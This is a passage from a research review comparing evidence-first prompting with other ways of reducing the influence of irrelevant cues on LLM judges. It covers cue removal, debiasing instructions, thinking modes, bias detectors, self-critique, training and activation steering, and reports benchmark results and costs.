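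| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 61.0 | +2.0 (0.1 to 4.0) | 59.2 → 60.8 | 1.0 → 0.8 |

The effects on evidence are clearer for the claims that the evidence can settle, which excludes those lacking enough information. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Evidence F1 | Joint score | Distractor leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.8) | −2.1 (−4.4 to 0.3) | +0.6 (−2.4 to 3.6) |
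| Qwen3-4B | −5.1 (−7.6 to −2.6) | −4.8 (−7.5 to −2.3) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
| Mistral-7B | +2.9 (0.2 to 5.8) | +2.4 (−0.6 to 5.6) | −0.3 (−1.4 to 0.6) |

Qwen3-4B was the only model that did the task well, and the evidence-first prompt made it slightly worse. The drop in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the drops in evidence F1 and in the joint score on these claims probably weren't. The prompt seems to have made the model more cautious, as it correctly labelled 80% of the refuted claims, down from 92%, and 97% of the claims that lacked enough information, up from 92%.

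SmolLM2's label accuracy rose by 9 points because it abstained more often, which was the correct response for a third of the sample. It correctly labelled 95% of the claims that lacked enough information, up from 38%. It did not use the evidence better, as more than 90% of the sentences it selected were still distractors. Its accuracy on supported claims fell from 94% to 64%, and it never identified a refuted claim under either prompt, so its accuracy on the claims that the evidence could settle fell from about 47% to 32%.

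Kim and colleagues tested only one wording of each prompt, and other small changes had effects of a similar size. For example, telling Qwen3-4B to focus on evidence against the claim raised its accuracy on refuted claims to 94%. The researchers recommend testing paraphrases to separate the effect of an instruction from that of its wording.

### Questions that need several facts

The same researchers tested a similar instruction on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages. One prompt asked for an answer, and the other told the model to identify the supporting facts first. Answer F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Joint F1 multiplies each question's answer F1 by its score for selecting supporting facts, so it is high only when both are high.

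| Model | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 19.2 → 18.5 | 1.1 → 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 → 71.6 | 77.3 → 79.2 | 57.5 → 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 → 52.8 | 63.6 → 62.5 | 38.0 → 36.4 |

Qwen3-4B selected slightly better facts but gave slightly worse answers, so its joint score was unchanged (95% confidence interval for the change, −3.3 to 3.1 points). The figures are consistent with a sample of only 200 questions, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points. The reply format again put the answer before the evidence.

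Singh's structured protocol, described earlier, gives better evidence about stronger models. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for criteria and exact evidence in a single call changed their agreement with human preferences by less than a point.

### Answering from the collected evidence alone

A more demanding design hides everything except the evidence from the call that gives the answer. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, tested this on agents that answer questions. Their method, EIR, works as follows:

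1. The agent sees the question and the titles of the available paragraphs.
2. It reads up to six paragraphs, one at a time. As it reads, it keeps a list of what it still needs to find out and a list of its conclusions, with citations.
3. A program copies every sentence the agent reads into an evidence store, which the agent can't edit.
4. A new call to the same model answers from the question and the stored sentences. It doesn't see the lists, the agent's reasoning or any answer the agent proposed.

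EIR's store contains whole paragraphs in their original wording, whereas Singh's evidence lock passed on only the judge's notes. EIR can still miss a fact if it doesn't read the paragraph that contains it.

In one example, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. The paragraphs identified his mother as Eleanor de Bohun and her sister as Mary de Bohun. The agent found both facts but settled on the wrong person while reading. The final call, which received only the question and the sentences, correctly answered Mary. Diehl and Lim recorded this run as an illustration, outside the scored tests.

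The main experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Each question came with 10 paragraphs, or 20 in MuSiQue. As a control, the researchers gave each model all the paragraphs in one call, with the same instructions for answering. The table compares answer F1, and the last column gives the difference in points with a 95% confidence interval.

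| Model | Dataset | All paragraphs | EIR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | HotpotQA | 72.1 | 72.6 | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.3) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.6 | 70.2 | +5.6 (3.4 to 7.7) |
| Haiku 4.5 | MuSiQue | 53.5 | 52.0 | −1.5 (−4.0 to 1.0) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | HotpotQA | 77.1 | 74.1 | −3.1 (−4.9 to −1.2) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.7 | 74.9 | +6.2 (4.3 to 8.2) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | MuSiQue | 57.8 | 57.5 | −0.3 (−2.8 to 2.2) |

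Selecting the evidence first raised accuracy for both models on one dataset, lowered it for one model on another, and made no clear difference elsewhere. EIR averaged 66.9 and the control 65.6.

The paper's headline gains are much larger, at 8 to 33 points, but they are gains over an agent that reads and answers in one continuous process. Some of that gap comes from formatting. With Haiku 4.5, 3% to 20% of the simpler agent's replies were unreadable, depending on the dataset, while almost all of EIR's were readable. When Diehl and Lim counted only the MuSiQue questions that both methods answered readably, EIR's advantage with Haiku fell from 11.2 points to 3.8.

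A further test suggests that the final call itself can help. Diehl and Lim had the agents search 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs, then compared each agent's submitted answer with the answer from the final call, which does not see the agent's earlier reasoning. Answer F1 rose from 43.6 to 64.8 over 909 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, and from 55.0 to 61.9 over 409 runs with Haiku. They note that some of the gain may come from better-worded answers. They also report no comparison with a second call that sees the earlier reasoning, so the benefit may come from answering again rather than from hiding that reasoning.

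### Right evidence, wrong answer

EIR answered 1,510 of the 6,000 questions (25%) wrong even after it had read every paragraph it needed. The rate ranged from 18% to 37% depending on the model and dataset, and these cases made up 55% of all its wrong answers. The figures overstate the problem because the scoring required an exact match, so some correct answers were counted as wrong for being worded differently.

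For the other 1,248 wrong answers, the evidence lacked at least one necessary paragraph. When the researchers added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, the model gave the exact answer in 335 cases (27%). Repeating the call without new evidence corrected only 17. Missing evidence therefore caused some of the errors, but the model still failed to give the exact answer to most of these questions when it had all the necessary paragraphs.

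Reading more text can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Diehl and Lim let the model choose up to two extra paragraphs for any question, it gained exact answers on 211 questions and lost them on 83.

### Should the explanation come before the score?

Citing evidence first is one way of explaining a verdict before giving it, so experiments on the order of explanations are also relevant. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 rate summaries from SummEval and dialogue responses from Topical-Chat. They measured how closely its ratings correlated with human ratings on four qualities in each dataset. This table averages the four correlations:

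| Reply format | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Unrestricted reply | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Putting the analysis first gave a higher correlation on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee concluded that neither order was significantly better. Asking for an explanation made more difference than where the explanation came. They suggest that a model that has to explain its score chooses one that is easier to explain. Removing the "score only" restriction also helped, even though the model still mostly replied with a single number.

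That experiment used one model, which is now old. More recently, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that OLMo2-32B agreed more with human annotators when it gave its score before the explanation. This comes from a note on the judge's setup, so it's weaker evidence than a dedicated experiment.

Whether a judge gives its reasons before or after the score can also change how high the score is. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when its reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first. All the sets of dialogues had problems such as repetition or contradiction, so the higher scores weren't necessarily more accurate. Anyone who changes the order should recheck any pass mark set under the old one.

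The most favourable results come from essay scoring. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, had GPT-OSS 120B score 1,500 school essays from 0 to 4. Their new prompts told the model to identify evidence in the essay and match it to the scoring rubric. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives the range across three school grades:

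| Prompt type | Ordinary version | Evidence-based version |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.63–0.64 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Scored examples | 0.69–0.71 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Chain of thought | 0.50–0.55 | 0.62–0.67 |

The evidence-based prompts did better in every comparison. But they also defined the skill being measured, described the writing task in more detail, and told the model to check whether something irrelevant, such as length, could explain what it had found. The biggest improvement came with examples that showed the evidence and reasoning behind each score. The experiment therefore can't show how much the evidence requirement contributed.

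Ordinary chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasons before scoring, did worse than a plain request for a score. The model gave about 59% of the essays a 2, while human raters gave that score to 20%.

### Calls, tokens and abstentions

The cost depends mainly on whether the method needs extra calls. These are the average figures per question for EIR and its one-call control, calculated from Diehl and Lim's totals:

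| | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paragraphs in one call | 1 | 2,095 | 43 | $0.0017 |
| EIR | 4.85 | 4,285 | 1,155 | $0.0074 |

EIR cost more than four times as much for an average gain of about one point. But the control works only when all the material fits in the prompt. An agent that must search for evidence needs several calls anyway, and EIR used far fewer than two methods that check or repeat the agent's work, which averaged 12 and 35. Letting EIR read extra paragraphs raised its number of calls by 37% and its share of exact answers by 2 points.

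When the judge already has the material, the main extra cost of a single-call evidence-first prompt is the additional output. In the OLMo2 experiment, asking for the score first and stopping there cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. At the Haiku 4.5 price that Diehl and Lim used, $5 per million output tokens, the extra 140 tokens would add about $70 per 100,000 verdicts. Quoting from a long document could cost considerably more.

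Splitting the work between calls can also make each explanation longer. The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested averaged 33 tokens per explanation in joint calls and 65 in separate calls. The longer explanations matched the human verdict slightly less often. Tapwal and colleagues' Proof-Before-Preference uses three turns for every comparison, and the later turns may have to repeat the earlier material.

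Another drawback is the number of items left undecided. Abstentions seem to account for much of what changed on FEVER, and Proof-Before-Preference produced mostly ties on near-identical summaries. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports an extreme case with a different defence, a "correctness-first" protocol. In 400 comparisons of plain answers with answers that included citations, GPT-5.5 returned 398 ties, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek returned only ties. A tie is reasonable if the two answers are equally correct, but anyone who has to choose between them needs another way to decide.

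## How does it compare with other ways to reduce the influence of cues?

There is too little direct evidence to rank evidence-first prompting against most of the alternatives. The clearest comparison is with a guard instruction, which protected judges better than evidence-first prompting when the cue was someone else's verdict. Researchers have mostly tested the other methods on different judges and cues, without an evidence-first prompt alongside, so a larger gain in one of those experiments doesn't show that the method is better.

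### Cue removal

Removing a cue guarantees that it has no effect. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that redacting the metadata of a proposed code change before an automated review restored vulnerability detection in every affected case.

Removing a cue is easiest when it has its own field, like a filename, a source label or a risk score. It is harder when a user mixes an opinion into a request, and impossible when the cue is part of the material. For some cues, the closest alternative to removal is to make them the same for every candidate. *Judging the Judges* recommends putting all answers in the same format before judging them.

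Removal also discards anything useful in the cue. The metadata of a code change, for example, helps a reviewer understand what the developer meant to do. Results from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, give a sense of what this can cost. They gave Qwen3-4B academic questions with two possible answers and added a claim that most people preferred one of them. Accuracy was 77.0% without the claim, 83.8% when the claim favoured the right answer and 70.1% when it favoured the wrong one. If the claim is right with probability q, the expected accuracy in percent is:

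83.8q + 70.1(1 − q)

This equals 77.0 when q is about 0.5, so the model benefited from any claim that was right more than half the time. If the majority were right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 82.4%, and removing the claim would lower it by 5.4 points. If the majority were right only 10% of the time, removing the claim would raise accuracy by about as much. The calculation assumes that the claim's reliability doesn't affect how the model responds to it.

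Liu and Gao's code-review experiment included both removal and an instruction to quote the code, and neither clearly helped against false assurances.

The summary experiment by Tapwal and colleagues also allows a rough comparison between Proof-Before-Preference and removing the labels. Judges using Proof-Before-Preference with labels visible generally called more ties than criterion-guided judges without labels. But the Proof-Before-Preference judges called ties just as often without labels, so the difference may only mean that their protocol produces more ties.

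When the cue is an earlier verdict, a system can hide it from the judge and still use it. The system can compare it with the judge's verdict afterwards and send disagreements to a person.

### General debiasing instructions

A debiasing instruction describes a bias and tells the model to avoid it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested such instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B across four families of bias:

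| Family | Example | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate | Accuracy | −4.4% |
| Information processing | The order of two items decides the choice | Accuracy | −1.1% |
| Information processing | The same | Position independence | −0.9% |
| Social | A stereotype fills in missing information | Accuracy | +5.9% |
| Response | The model picks the first answer in a survey | Position independence | +40.5% |

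Position independence is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the proportion of the time the model chooses the first option. A model that chooses it 78% of the time scores 0.44. The large gain came from opinion questions, which have no right answer. The instructions made almost no difference when the model compared two items, a task closer to what a judge does.

The effects may also not be improvements over an ordinary prompt. Huang and colleagues calculate them as the score under a "neutral" prompt minus the score under a "biased" one, and they separately describe an ordinary prompt with neither framing. If the "biased" prompt encouraged the bias, some of the gain comes from using a worse baseline than the ordinary prompt.

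An instruction to avoid bias also depends on the model's ability to recognise bias. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2 7B Chat labelled over 90% of unbiased content as biased. That model is old and small, and the test concerned social bias.

*Judging the Judges* compares more structured instructions on five judges. With one prompt, the judge had to write a chain of thought before its verdict, and with another it had to give scores on five criteria. A combined method used both, ran the prompt twice with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The table shows percentage agreement with human labels. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers, while LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

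| Judge | MT-Bench: basic | Chain of thought | Combined | LLMBar: basic | Chain of thought | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

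The 95% confidence intervals on MT-Bench are about ±5 points. Only three improvements on that benchmark remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons: Claude's two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's with the combined method.

The combined method did badly with some judges on LLMBar because one answer is always better, which makes every tie a mistake. Swapping the order without the other instructions lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

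Agreement with people is also a poor measure of resistance to cues. In a separate test, the judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Claude's preference for markdown (the share of verdicts favouring it minus the share favouring prose) was 0.68 with the basic prompt. It fell to 0.49 with chain of thought but rose to 0.73 with the combined method, even though that method improved Claude's agreement with people the most.

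None of the strategies described in *Judging the Judges* requires quotations, so the results don't show whether citing evidence would do better than chain of thought.

### Reasoning before judging

Some models can write a long chain of thought before they reply. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models with this "thinking" mode on and off. The judges chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. These are the averages across the four categories for the largest model, Qwen3 4B:

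| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Thinking helped most with reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. A rubric did better on safety, at 95% compared with 88% for thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the rubric's explicit criteria, such as what counts as a proper refusal. An evidence-first checklist might help in a similar way, but they didn't test one.

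They also measured how consistent Qwen3 4B's verdicts were when they changed the order of the answers or added a cue:

| Change | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name of the source | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Demographic label | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

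But with source names such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", consistency on difficult chat fell from 85.7% without thinking to 83.7% with it. Both modes also ran with some randomness, and the comparison doesn't include repeat runs without a cue, so some of the improvement elsewhere could come from more stable verdicts in general.

A model can also reason correctly and then defer to a cue. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model worked out that a clock on a fast-moving spaceship appears to run slow. But the prompt attributed the opposite answer to "authoritative analysis", and the model deferred to that authority and chose the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues found that judges with tools show the same over-trust.

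### A second model that detects bias

Another approach is to have a separate model check the judge. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD) to do this:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the item, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of the biases. It explains whether the verdict looks biased and answers yes or no.
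3. If the answer is yes, the judge sees the explanation and decides again.
4. The process repeats until the detector answers no or reaches a limit.

The researchers trained the detector on about 1,670 explanations from a larger model. They kept an explanation only if its conclusion matched the result of a test of whether the cue had turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points and consistency by 10.9. The consistency measure counts only items that the judge gets right both with and without the cue.

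Most of the accuracy gain came from the verbosity test, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points, compared with 9.9 for claimed majority opinions and 8.5 for emotional tone. The verbosity test was more lopsided than most real comparisons. The right answer was just a final number, averaging 2 tokens, and the wrong one was a full worked solution, averaging 139.

The detector may also have done more than remove bias. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right answer 92% of the time in the verbosity test, but it was right both with and without the cue on only 44% of items, so it was right on at most 52% of items without the cue. The detector may have helped to solve the problems or made the judge more likely to choose the short answer. However, it still detected bias well in a diagnostic test where the longer answer was always right, so it had learned more than a rule about length.

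The detector's reported average advantage of 12.8 points over a debiasing prompt comes from one judge, Llama 3.1 70B. Verbosity again raises the average most, with an advantage of 36 points, compared with 4 to 6 for the other three biases. On outside benchmarks, the 8B detector improved average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, and a 14B version by about 5 to 11. Yang and colleagues compared the detector with debiasing prompts and other trained judges, but not with an evidence-first prompt.

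### Asking the judge to check itself

Yin and colleagues tested whether a judge could do the detector's job itself. They compared the self-critique method from their citation test with the 8B detector and with a warning that named the bias in advance. They used the same three judges and 500 items for each of seven biases. The table shows the change from an ordinary prompt in percentage points, averaged across the three judges. The change is in consistency for order bias and in accuracy for the other biases.

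| Cue | Warning | Detector | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.1 | +6.3 | +6.9 |
| Order | +1.6 | −10.8 | +2.2 |
| Claimed majority opinion | +2.5 | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| Emotional tone | +2.2 | +2.2 | +3.4 |
| Invented citations | +15.7 | +6.5 | +10.5 |
| Confident wording | +2.4 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| Polished formatting | −0.6 | −2.1 | +2.4 |

Self-critique helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The detector made the judges worse in five of the nine combinations involving biases it was not trained on (citations, confidence and formatting). It also made all three judges less consistent on order, which it was trained to handle.

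The self-critique call includes the judge's earlier verdict, so the model might defend it. The researchers checked this by telling Claude Opus 4.6 that the verdict came from another model, which changed the results by less than a point.

Self-critique improved Claude's results by an average of 3.1 points when the prompt named the bias, and by 1.8 when it asked about "any systematic bias". Small differences in these results may be due to chance, because Claude's consistency on order ranged from 91.2% to 92.6% across three reported results for the same method.

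The gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, as in the citation test, a judge could improve on every test except order just by opposing the cue. Second, the ordinary prompt banned explanations while the self-critique call asked for step-by-step reasoning, and no control had the judge reason about the answers and decide again without considering bias. The study also did not include an evidence-first prompt.

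### Training against cues

Training can reduce a model's reliance on cues without a special prompt or extra calls. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers and penalises it for others. They added a claimed majority opinion to 4,637 two-option questions and made it right half the time, so following it would be no better than guessing. The rewards were:

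| Model's answer | Claim favours the wrong answer | Claim favours the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Replies in the required format received a further 0.1. A model that knows the answer always gets the highest reward by giving it. If it doesn't know the answer, following the claim earns an average of 0.25, while opposing it earns 0.6. The reward therefore encourages some guessing against the claim, even though the claim contains no information.

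The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy before and after training, in percent, on subjects that weren't in the training data:

| Cue | Cue favours the wrong answer | Cue favours the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority opinion | 70.1 → 83.3 | 83.8 → 91.9 |
| Claimed authority | 73.1 → 75.6 | 82.5 → 87.9 |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 45.9 → 85.0 | 78.8 → 77.5 |

Accuracy without a cue also rose after training, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so part of the improvement did not come from resisting cues. After training, a false majority opinion lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, down from 6.9, but a false claim of authority lowered it by 8.8 points, up from 3.9.

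The improvement with irrelevant details needs checking because the model's four baseline results for this cue are almost identical on the validation and test sets, even though the sets cover different subjects. One set of results may have been copied by mistake. On two other benchmarks, irrelevant details did little harm before training, and accuracy rose by only 1.5 and 4 points afterwards.

Training didn't fix the model's preference for the first option. When the right answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

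Balancing right and wrong claims in training was important. When the researchers trained the model only on false claims, the share of answers that stayed unchanged rose from 64% to 84% when the majority was wrong, but fell from 90% to 71% when the majority was right, because the model had learned to distrust the majority. The main version avoided most of this problem. Wang and colleagues report that a separate check found no rejection of legitimate authority, but they call for broader tests of excessive scepticism.

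Another comparison used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In a sample of 50 replies, 89% contained statements about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant subject knowledge. A judge's statement that it ignored a cue is therefore weak evidence that it did. The comparisons didn't include an evidence-first prompt.

Huang and colleagues changed a model's internal activations instead of retraining it. They found a direction in the activations associated with each family of bias and steered the activations away from that direction as the model answered. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26–32%. Steering barely affected Llama's other abilities, but it lowered Qwen's performance by up to 19 points when it targeted judgement biases. They did not compare steering with evidence-first prompting either.

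### Access, cost and weaknesses

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Cues tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-first prompting | Prompt | Longer replies, sometimes more calls | User claims, source labels, style, expert notes, false code notes | The cue can affect which evidence the judge cites and how it weighs it |
| Cue removal | Input | Small if a program can find the cue | Code-change metadata, notes about code, source labels | Loses useful information and misses unknown cues |
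| Debiasing instruction | Prompt | A few more tokens | Order, length, style, citations, majority opinion, stereotypes, irrelevant numbers | Can help with one bias and worsen another |
| Thinking before judging | Model with a thinking mode | About 1.8 times the computation for Qwen3 4B | Order, length, majority opinion, source and demographic labels, irrelevant details | The model can reason correctly and still defer to the cue |
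| Separate detector | Judge's input and verdict, plus a second model | About 1.5 seconds and $0.002 per item | Order, length, majority opinion, tone, citations, confidence, formatting | Unreliable on order and unfamiliar cues |
| Self-critique | Prompt and first verdict | Two more calls | The same seven as the detector | Can recognise false evidence and keep the verdict |
| Training against cues | Model weights | A training run, but no extra calls afterwards | Majority opinion, authority, irrelevant details, order | Resistance to one cue may not transfer to others |
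| Activation steering | Model's internal activations | Finding the directions for each model | Judgement, information-processing, social and response biases | Can damage other abilities |
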